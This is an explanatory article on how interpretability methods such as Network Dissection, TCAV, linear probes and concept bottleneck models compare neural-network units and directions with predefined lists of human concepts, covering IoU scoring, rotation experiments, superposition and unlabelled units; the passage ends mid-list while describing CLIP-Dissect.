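# Predefined concept dictionaries in network dissection, TCAV and concept bottleneck models

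## Units, directions and lists of human concepts

A neural network that classifies photographs computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and its answer, and none of them is labelled with a meaning. In concept-based interpretability, researchers take concepts people already have, such as "airplane", "striped" or "bone spur", and look for something inside the network that corresponds to them. Several well-known methods start from a predefined list of concepts. Network Dissection scores individual components of a network against a large collection of labelled images. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a network's answer is to a concept that an analyst has defined by examples. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, then use those predictions to produce the answer.

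A *concept dictionary* is a list of human concepts, fixed before the analysis, that researchers compare with a network's internals. It makes explanations understandable to people who have never trained a network. A radiologist, for example, can understand an explanation that mentions bone spurs. However, the analysis can only describe the network using concepts on the list. How much this limitation matters depends on what the network's internals are like.

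### Inside a scene classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a network of a standard design, VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resort or airfield. VGG-16 calculates in stages called *layers*, each of which takes the numbers from the stage before and passes on new ones. The first 13 layers are convolutional, meaning that each has a set of small filters that slide across the picture. At every position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a small patch, and the network then sets negative results to zero. Three more layers combine the results into one score per scene. The network learns the filters' weights through training, which adjusts them photograph after photograph so that the scene scores are right more often.

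One filter, together with the map of numbers it produces, is a *unit*. (In layers without maps, a unit is a single neuron with a single number.) A unit's output for a given picture is its *activation*. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units. After training, unit 150's activation is high where the photograph shows an airplane. The training data had no label for airplanes. Five of the scene classes relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck, runway), but photographs of those places don't always include an airplane. To check the unit, Bau and colleagues used ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs sorted by object, and counted a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation passed 23.4. This simple rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

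A whole layer's response to a photograph can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and *m* numbers fix a point in a space of *m* dimensions, where distances and angles work the same way. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, joins all of a layer's maps into one list of *m* numbers. With VGG-16's usual input size, each of the 512 maps in the last convolutional layer is 14 by 14, so *m* is 14 × 14 × 512, or 100,352. A common shortcut is to average each map down to one number, which reduces *m* to 512. Either way, each photograph becomes a point, and a collection of photographs becomes a cloud of points whose shape one can study.

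A *direction* is a weighted combination of the layer's units, written as a vector **v** with one weight per unit. How far a photograph with activations **h** lies along it is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, **v** · **h** = v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ. For example, if a direction has a weight of 0.8 on unit 150, 0.6 on a second unit, which responds to tarmac, and 0 on the rest, a photograph that gives those two units activations of 20 and 10 scores 22. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so a method that looks for concepts along directions can choose any single unit as well as many other combinations of units.

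### What a linear probe measures

To test whether a network's last convolutional layer represents snow, a researcher can run photographs with and without snow through the trained network and train a small classifier on that layer's activations alone. A linear classifier used this way is called a *linear probe*. It computes **w** · **h** + b, where **h** is the vector of activations, and classifies a photograph as "snow" when the result is above zero. The boundary between the two classes is flat, and **w** is the direction perpendicular to it. Training the probe doesn't change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

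The probe's accuracy on fresh photographs measures how well a flat boundary can separate the two groups at that layer, not how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio attached probes along ResNet-50, an object classifier, to predict the object class. The error fell from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent after the last block of layers. Yet no layer can add information about the photograph that its input lacked. The error fell because the network had rearranged the existing information so that a flat boundary could separate the classes better. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout has at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

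A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers already cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the remedies. Hewitt and Liang, for example, train the same probe on randomized labels, which it can only memorize, and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tend to do badly on the random labels, which is a good reason to prefer them to more flexible probes.

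Belinkov's broader criticism is that probing measures accuracy without reference to the task the network was built for. A successful probe shows that the concept is decodable from the layer, but not that the scene scores depend on it.

### Three forms of dictionary

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, counts any notion as a concept if people can describe it in natural language and attach it as a label to an input or a patch of one. In practice, the labels come in three forms, and the form determines which questions an analyst can ask.

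Some dictionaries consist of images labelled pixel by pixel. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection with 1,197 visual concepts in which a single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Because the labels have locations, an analyst can check where in an image a unit responds as well as whether it does. However, people have to draw all the outlines. For the 2020 study of the scene classifier, the group used a second network to draw the outlines for 1,825 concepts, so that dictionary was partly machine-made.

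An analyst can also define a concept by examples, as in TCAV. To define "striped", the analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures for contrast. Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine, and the concept need not have played any part in the network's training. The resulting concept is whatever the chosen pictures have in common and the random ones lack, so if the striped things all happen to stand on grass, it will partly represent grass as well as stripes.

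The remaining option is to supply the concept labels during training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, describes networks of the form f(g(x)). The first part, g, turns the input x (a knee X-ray, for instance) into one value for each named concept, such as bone spurs. The second part, f, receives only those values and predicts the severity of arthritis. The dictionary is therefore one of the network's layers rather than a tool applied after training. In its basic form, the approach needs concept labels for every training image, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists first among the approach's problems.

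### A map from the machine's space to a human one

Kim and colleagues describe a framework that fits all of these methods. It represents the network's state in a vector space E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations, and human thinking in another space, E_h, whose axes are human concepts. Nobody has a full list of those concepts. An interpretation is a function g from E_m to E_h, and it is linear when each concept's value is a weighted sum of the network's numbers. (This g is more general than the g of a bottleneck model, though it does a similar job.) A concept dictionary covers only a limited number of the axes in E_h. To get a value for "airplane", Network Dissection examines one unit at a time, TCAV fits a direction, and a bottleneck model learns the map during training. All three methods rely on the assumption that a human concept has a counterpart in E_m and that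 a simple map is enough to recover it.

Kim and colleagues concede in the TCAV paper that g may fail to explain some of what is in E_m and will unavoidably miss some human concepts. Been Kim, the paper's first author, has since taken a stronger position. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) draw machine concepts and human concepts as two sets that overlap only in part, and they expect that a closer look would reveal differences even inside the overlap. Their example of a machine concept without a human name is whatever lay behind move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players. This is a position paper, and the mismatch is its premise, not a result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) build the same premise into their definition of a concept in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where a concept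 is a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. A long enough dictionary could in principle cover every concept in a network under Schwalbe's definition, but this is not guaranteed under theirs.

The assumption that a simple map can recover concepts from a network's activations is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the phrase. Under this hypothesis, networks represent features, roughly the properties of an input that matter for their task, as directions in activation space. The paper gives a reasonable argument for this, which is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can pick up a feature stored along a direction in one step, while a feature stored in a more complicated way takes more computation.

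The hypothesis that every feature is a direction looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weaker claim, that *some* features are directions, has plenty of support and is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues object that many papers simply assume it. Their most instructive case for anyone writing a concept list is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99 percent when researchers relabelled the same boards as "my stone" and "your stone". The network already contained the information, but the first list's categories didn't match how the network represented it.

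The evidence for vision models is mixed. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether a change such as small to big follows the same direction in very different kinds of picture. Within one kind, almost every concept has a direction that can be distinguished from chance. Across kinds, the directions become inconsistent in networks trained on class labels, as the scene classifier was, but stay more consistent in models that resemble CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. A direction fitted on one kind of picture may therefore not work for another. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINOv2, proposes that concepts there are bounded regions around typical points, which would make a direction at best an approximation.

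### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units are less tidy than unit 150. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several things that people regard as unrelated. Elhage and colleagues note that units with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models. Operations such as setting negative values to zero act on each unit separately, which encourages features to align with the unit axes but does not guarantee that they will. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example of misalignment. If two features lie on the axes of two units and both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, although the features are still perpendicular and no information has been lost. A linear probe would still find both features, but examining the units one at a time would not separate them.

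In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has units by storing them along overlapping directions. A space of *m* dimensions can hold only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *m*. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but this does little harm as long as few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest; when each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Shi and colleagues analyze a smaller case, with two on-off features in one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. If each is on 1 percent of the time, a decoder that reads positive values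 as f₁ and negative values as f₂ recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent. It is still unclear how well superposition describes large trained networks. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units can also arise when there are no more features than units, so finding them doesn't establish superposition.

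Anyone who compares a network with a fixed list of concepts must ask whether the list contains what the network represents, whether the network uses the concepts found in it, and whether a named score means only what its name says. Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit which matches a perfectly understandable concept will still score badly if Broden lacks that concept, and its low score can't be distinguished from that of a unit with no clear meaning. Even when a listed concept such as snow can be decoded from a layer, the scene scores may not depend on it. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activation tracked the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. They would rather label it "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, because the match was partial and nobody had worked out where the machine's version differs from the human one.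 The value labelled "bone spurs" in a bottleneck model may also differ from the human concept, at least when both parts of the model are trained together, because training then adjusts the value to help predict arthritis as well as to identify bone spurs correctly.

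## Network Dissection: scoring single units against the Broden images

Network Dissection treats each unit's activations as a rough outline of one kind of thing in photographs, then checks those outlines against a labelled collection. Bau and colleagues wanted to test for colours and textures as well as whole objects, so they merged five existing image collections into Broden (from "broadly and densely labeled"). Its concepts fall into six categories.

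| Category | Source | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scenes | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Parts of objects | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | computed from the pixels | 11 | 59,250 |

These counts add up to 1,376, but the stated total is 1,197. Bau and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps a word that occurs in two categories counts only once in the total. In their conference talk, Bau and colleagues said the collection has 63,305 images.

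The five sources used different vocabularies, so the group merged labels that shared a synonym until every concept corresponded to an English word. They blocked 29 synonyms as too general (such as "machine" for "car") and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. They also ignored position, so a region that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat" and as "leg". A unit that responded only to left legs could therefore never get the label "left leg". Software gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names, following an earlier model of how people name colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most other labels apply to outlined regions.

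### From activation map to label

The method needs no training. It runs the Broden images through a finished network and handles each unit *k* separately:

1. Record the unit's activation map for every image.
2. Find the threshold T that only the top 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between the original positions by interpolation.
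4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. They form the unit's *mask* for that image, M_k(x).
5. Compare the masks with the regions L_c(x) that carry the label of each concept *c*.

The comparison uses *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums run over the images before the division, so the result is one ratio for the whole dataset, and images with large regions count for more. The sums skip images that have no labels in the concept's category. Otherwise a unit's score would fall when it responded to a dog in a photograph from the texture collection, where dogs are not labeled.

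If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that exceeds this threshold for several concepts is labelled only with the highest-scoring one. To summarize a layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, meaning the different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten units labelled "dog" add one to the count.

### What an IoU above 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels, the concept "dog" covers 200,000, and the two overlap on 12,000. Together they cover 50,000 + 200,000 − 12,000 = 238,000 pixels, so the IoU is 12,000 / 238,000, or 0.050. The unit gets the label "dog" even though only 24 percent of the pixels in its masks lie on dogs and the masks cover only 6 percent of the dog pixels.

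This is still far from chance. If the mask's 50,000 pixels are the top 0.5 percent, the images contain 10 million pixels, of which dogs cover 2 percent. A mask of the same size scattered at random would overlap with dogs on about 1,000 pixels, a twelfth of the unit's actual overlap. Even if the whole mask lay on dogs, the IoU would be only 50,000 / 200,000, or 0.25, because the mask is so much smaller than the concept. Coarse maps lower scores further, since an enlarged map of a few hundred cells can't follow the outline of a leg.

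A label therefore means only that, where the unit is most active, the concept is present much more often than chance would predict. A unit labeled "dog" may also respond to other things or miss most dogs, even if it has a high score. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, scored 0.152 for "dog" but also responded to horses, and a unit that scored 0.144 for "airplane" also responded to white ellipsoids. A unit with a low score can still be useful. The VGG-16 airplane unit classified airplane photographs well, but its IoU was only 9.0 percent when Bau and colleagues scored it in 2020.

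Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the order of the networks stable. That supports using 0.04 to compare networks, but it is weaker support for the name of any particular unit, which also depends on the activation threshold. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied that threshold in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the paper. Two of their units matched paintings and horses under a tight threshold, but the best match for both was the colour brown under a loose one. This is partly because a mask that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with any concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of them, so the standard setting rules out very common colours. The labels describe only the strongest 0.5 percent of a unit's activations.

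Unlike some simpler scores, IoU penalizes labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) considers a unit that activates only on cats and dogs. A score that measures only how much of the unit's activity falls within the concept is perfect for both "pet" and the overly broad "animal". IoU is perfect only for "pet", because animals that the unit missed lower the score for "animal". Later work has kept IoU but allowed more labels. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) applies it to logical combinations of concepts, so a unit like the one in GoogLeNet could be labeled "dog or horse".

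### The rotation experiment

A label on a single unit would mean little if almost any weighted combination of units matched some concept equally well. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that individual high-level units were no more interpretable than random combinations of them.

Bau and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, which they had trained on 205 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. They drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional activation space and applied it to the layer's output f(x), so that each new axis is a weighted combination of the old units. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between the photographs' activation vectors. It also loses no information. If g is the rest of the network, undoing the rotation before applying g gives the same output, since g(QᵀQf(x))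 = g(f(x)).

They then ran Network Dissection on the new axes, treating each axis as a unit, and found 80 percent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further.

Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can also learn from the rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's lower layers, then reset and retrained the upper ones, with and without a random rotation between the two groups. Accuracy on 365 kinds of scene was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and more steeply in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

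The rotation experiment is good evidence that individual units in these layers match concepts better than random directions do. But random directions are a weak comparison, because in 256 dimensions a random direction is typically within about four degrees of perpendicular to any given one. If the best direction for "snow" combined three units, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it. TCAV and linear probes fit their directions to examples of the concept, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a fitted direction would match a concept less well than the best unit does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify a group of units that jointly represents a concept.

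A fairer test would search for the best rotation. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Their targets included grammatical correctness, ratings of how pleasant words are, and the activations of other language models. For each target, they found the single axis that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on fresh text. They compared the original units, random rotations, and a rotation optimized to give the best matches. The units generally beat the random rotations, though often narrowly. When the target was another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The optimized rotation beat the units in all 12 models on every target, usually by a wide margin. Single units in these models therefore carry some meaning of their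 own, but most of the structure that matches the targets lies along other directions.

The evidence for single units looks stronger in vision networks. De Varda and colleagues cite work by Khosla and colleagues (2026) in which the original axes of convolutional networks came much closer to the best rotation. The axes also recur across networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares copies of a small image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Their units match each other better than randomly rotated axes do, and the match gradually worsens as the rotation increases.

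### Why the unit axes are special

The most likely cause in vision networks is the *ReLU*, a step that sets negative values to zero in each unit separately. When a network's design singles out a set of axes in this way, Elhage and colleagues call those axes a *privileged basis*.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can compensate after a ReLU for only two kinds of axis change made before it, reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. It can't compensate for a rotation. For example, suppose a layer with two units has the values (3, −2) for one input and (3, −5) for another before the ReLU. The ReLU turns both into (3, 0), so the rest of the network can't tell them apart. If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become about (3.5, 0.7) and (5.7, −1.4),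 which the ReLU turns into (3.5, 0.7) and (5.7, 0). No linear step could produce both results from the original output (3, 0), so rotating before the ReLU changes what the network computes. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the layer's finished output.

If the ReLU makes the unit axes special, removing it should remove the effect of rotation. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained to classify objects. The share of units with a concept label fell as the axes turned in an ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It didn't fall in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. Even before rotation, these last two networks had far fewer labelled units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

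The case for applying Network Dissection to individual units in a new network depends on the layer, and it is weak where no activation function acts on the units. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) similarly concludes from its experiments that concepts line up with units because of design choices such as the activation function, and not as a natural consequence of deep learning.

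Even with a ReLU, single units don't capture everything a network learns. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. The joined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at most layers when the connection could only reorder and rescale units, and almost none when it could mix them freely. The two networks had learned similar units, but part of what they shared was spread across combinations of units.

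The units' advantage is harder to explain in the language models. De Varda and colleagues examined the *residual stream*, a running total to which each block of the model adds its output, and no ReLU acts on it. The advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training, so most of it is learned. One possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones. They didn't test this by training models with other algorithms, so they leave it as a possibility.

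### Comparing layers and networks

Because the same images and thresholds apply to every network, the number of unique detectors can be compared across networks. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects and parts become common in later ones. Zhou and colleagues counted units in a version trained on scenes, including only those whose descriptions human raters had accepted. In the first layer, 36 of 57 such units responded to colours and 2 to objects. In the fifth, 12 of 194 responded to colours and 114 to objects.

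In VGG-16, the number of object classes that units match still rises near the end of the network. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found 28 in the third-to-last convolutional layer and 51 in the last. The number of object parts fell slightly, from 25 to 22. These counts aren't comparable with those from 2017, because the 2020 study used the top 1 percent of activations and a different list of concepts.

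Zhou and colleagues rank the designs by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes have more unique detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen or a street involves several kinds of object. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives exact counts for object concepts alone. The last column of the table shows the number of different objects divided by the number of units in the layer, which is 256 in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152.

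| Network | Training images | Units that detect objects | Different objects detected | Different objects per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 49 | 21 | 8.2 |
| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 81 | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet (objects) | 858 | 75 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Places (scenes) | 774 | 84 | 4.1 |

ResNet detects about twice as many different objects as AlexNet when both are trained on scenes, but it has eight times as many units, so AlexNet detects more objects per unit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may favour large networks, and VGG has the highest ratio when they divide by the number of units. They prefer the plain count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers.

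Width probably explains part of ResNet's lead in unique detectors. Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and replaced the layers after it with a simpler final stage. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original, and many more unique detectors appeared. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add significantly more, so widening alone would not close the gap with ResNet. They suggest that either AlexNet can't separate more concepts or the task doesn't require more.

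The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. Bau and colleagues examined AlexNets trained without human labels on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but far fewer object detectors than networks trained on labelled scenes or objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network to write captions, and it also developed many object detectors. Detailed human descriptions seem to lead to object detectors even without a fixed set of classes.

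Some changes to training affected the detectors much more than the accuracy, though starting from different random weights made little difference to either. Adding *batch normalization*, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0 to 50.5 percent but sharply reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. The drop in detectors can't be a general rule, though, because ResNet uses batch normalization throughout and has the most unique detectors of all.

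Retraining a network shows that a unit's label can be only a loose description of what it detects. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on scenes. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. Among the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour, while only 13 moved to a similar type of object. One unit began as a detector of white dogs, passed through the labels "white" and "crystalline", and ended as a detector of waterfalls. It may have responded to pale, uneven surfaces throughout, with dogs as the closest match in its original training data.

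## Units that match no concept on the list

Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit with a clear meaning can go unlabeled because Broden lacks the right concept. They also asked people to judge the units, which gives some idea of how often this happens.

The human evaluation used the scene-trained AlexNet from the rotation experiment, because an earlier study had produced human descriptions of its units. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the regions of highest activation highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. A unit counted as interpretable if raters agreed with the earlier human description. For these units, raters also judged Network Dissection's label, and a second group judged the human descriptions again to show how consistent people are.

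| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection trails people by 20 percentage points in conv5 and by 45 in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the result in conv1 to the list, where Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the units that people could describe. Some differences are minor, as with a conv4 unit that a person described as "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection labelled "crosswalk".

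### How many units get a label

MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page from the project, lists the 99 labelled conv5 units of a scene-trained AlexNet. If that network is comparable to the one the raters saw, at least 95 of the 194 interpretable units fell below the IoU threshold of 0.04. The gap is larger in conv3, where MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists 101 labelled units and people could interpret 247. The raters may also have accepted some labels below the threshold, since 71 percent of 194 is about 138, well above 99.

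Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts. They did not report how many units had a label, but the number was at least 93 and probably higher, since several units shared concepts such as "airplane". In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, they found that the layer with the most matching units had 67.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors. This overstates the case for ResNet-152, where Zhou, Bau and Torralba found that object detectors alone make up about two-fifths of the units in the layer. Still, more than half of the units have no object label.

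### Missing words and poor reference labels

The final layer of a classifier is a good place to test the list, because each unit there has a known meaning, the class whose score it produces. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) tested Network Dissection on the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on 365 kinds of scene. Broden contains the names of only 267 of these scenes, so Network Dissection could not give the other 98 units their exact names.

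Even when the right word was available, Network Dissection chose it for only 44 percent of the 267 units. This may be partly because Broden has an average of only 38 images per scene. The reference labels can also be wrong. The network that drew the outlines for the 2020 study had an average IoU of only 23.4 percent on objects against human outlines, so a unit could detect an object well and still match the network's outlines poorly.

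### Combinations and unrelated concepts

A unit may respond to something that the list can express only by combining several words. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such combinations in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, using 1,105 concepts. Three concepts in a row already allow more than a billion sequences, so they used a *beam search*, which keeps only the best candidates at each step:

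1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the unit and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept on the list, using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The search can miss a good formula whose parts score badly on their own. It is also slow. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* includes a faster version that estimates each formula's score first and skips the exact calculation if the estimate is too low for the formula to be kept.

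The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit had the label "bullring" at an IoU of 0.05. Its IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and to 0.17 with ten, using a formula that covered pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The unit detected sports grounds in general, so the single label was too narrow. Part of the average gain is automatic, because longer formulas give the search more ways to fit any unit, including one with no clear meaning.

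To find out whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units themselves. They judged 88 to be meaningful. Of these, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, and 10 had formulas that narrowed a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 28 had formulas whose objects shared a visual pattern that the words didn't name. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden.

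The remaining 40 units, or 31 percent, were polysemantic. Such a unit can easily miss the threshold. The 50,000-pixel mask in the earlier example would have an IoU of 0.25 if it lay entirely on dogs. If it were instead spread evenly over eight unrelated things covering 200,000 pixels each, its IoU with each would be only 6,250 / 243,750, or 0.026. Even the correct formula, which joins all eight with OR, would have an IoU of only 50,000 / 1,600,000, or 0.031, because the mask covers so little of what the formula describes.

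### Encoded absences

A unit's activation can also depend on the absence of a concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This requires a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, plus a source of positive input. Suppose a unit that helps recognize Irish setters computes max(0, s − 2t), where s measures reddish fur and t measures a spaniel's snout. If s = 5, the activation is 5 when there is no spaniel snout (t = 0) and falls to 0 when a snout raises t to 3.

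Network Dissection could at best label this unit "fur", because it looks only at regions where the activation is high, and those never include the spaniel's snout. The NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas doesn't solve the problem. "NOT blue" means that the unit's mask rarely overlaps with blue regions in the labelled images. That would be true whether blue suppresses the unit or fails to activate it, since the activation after the ReLU is zero in both cases.

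To find concepts whose absence a unit encodes, Hesse and colleagues look for the images that give the unit's lowest value before the ReLU. They demonstrate this on a small network that they built by hand to distinguish left-to-right movement from movement in both directions. One of its outputs subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. The images that activate this output most show only left-to-right motion, so they don't reveal the subtraction, but the images that minimize it show right-to-left motion. They report that encoded absences are also common in trained image classifiers and matter most when the classes are similar, as with dog breeds.

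### Patterns without a name

It is much harder to show that a unit tracks a real pattern for which people have no word. In the 2017 study, raters did not agree with the human description for 62 of the 256 conv5 units. Oikarinen and Weng mention a unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 for which neither human annotators nor an automatic captioning method found a clear concept. We would expect such units if Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are right that networks have concepts without human names, but also if some units were just noisy. Mu and Andreas list noisy activations, errors by the units and concepts absent from Broden as possible reasons for the behaviour that their formulas leave unexplained, but they can't tell from their experiment which of these are responsible.

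### What a missing label shows

A missing label is evidence that the unit does not detect the concepts on the list. For example, if Broden has many well-outlined images of dogs and a unit's IoU with "dog" is close to zero, the unit's strongest activations do not pick out dogs, at least in images like those. The layer may still represent dogs along a direction that combines several units.

A unit that matches no concept on the list may still be meaningful. A researcher can narrow down why it has no match by trying formulas that combine more concepts, a larger concept list, or images that minimize the unit's activation. If all of these fail, the unit may be responding to a pattern that has no name, or its activations may be noise.

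A unit's failure to match any concept on the list doesn't show that the unit is unimportant. In 2020, Bau and colleagues switched off units one at a time and found that units that mattered to many scene classes matched concepts better than those that mattered to only one class or none. An unlabelled unit is therefore somewhat more likely to have a narrow role, but it could still be essential to a single class.

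Units that match concepts well can be associated with worse performance. Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their list of concepts contained common words, parts of speech and measures of how many words the sentences share. The better a unit matched a formula built from these concepts, the *less* accurate the model was when the unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). The well-matched units often tracked shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction. In the scene network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Matching against a list of simple concepts finds units that do simple things, and whether those units are the useful ones depends on the task.

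### Labels from an open vocabulary

Logical formulas extend the list, but they still need outlined images, as *CoSy* (2024) notes. Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained to give an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. It needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English:

1. Use CLIP to compute a vector for every image and every word, and multiply them to get a table of how well each word fits each image.
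2. Run the images through the network under study and average each unit's activation map, so that the unit has one number per image.
3. Compare the unit's numbers with each word's column in the table, and label the unit with the word that matches best.

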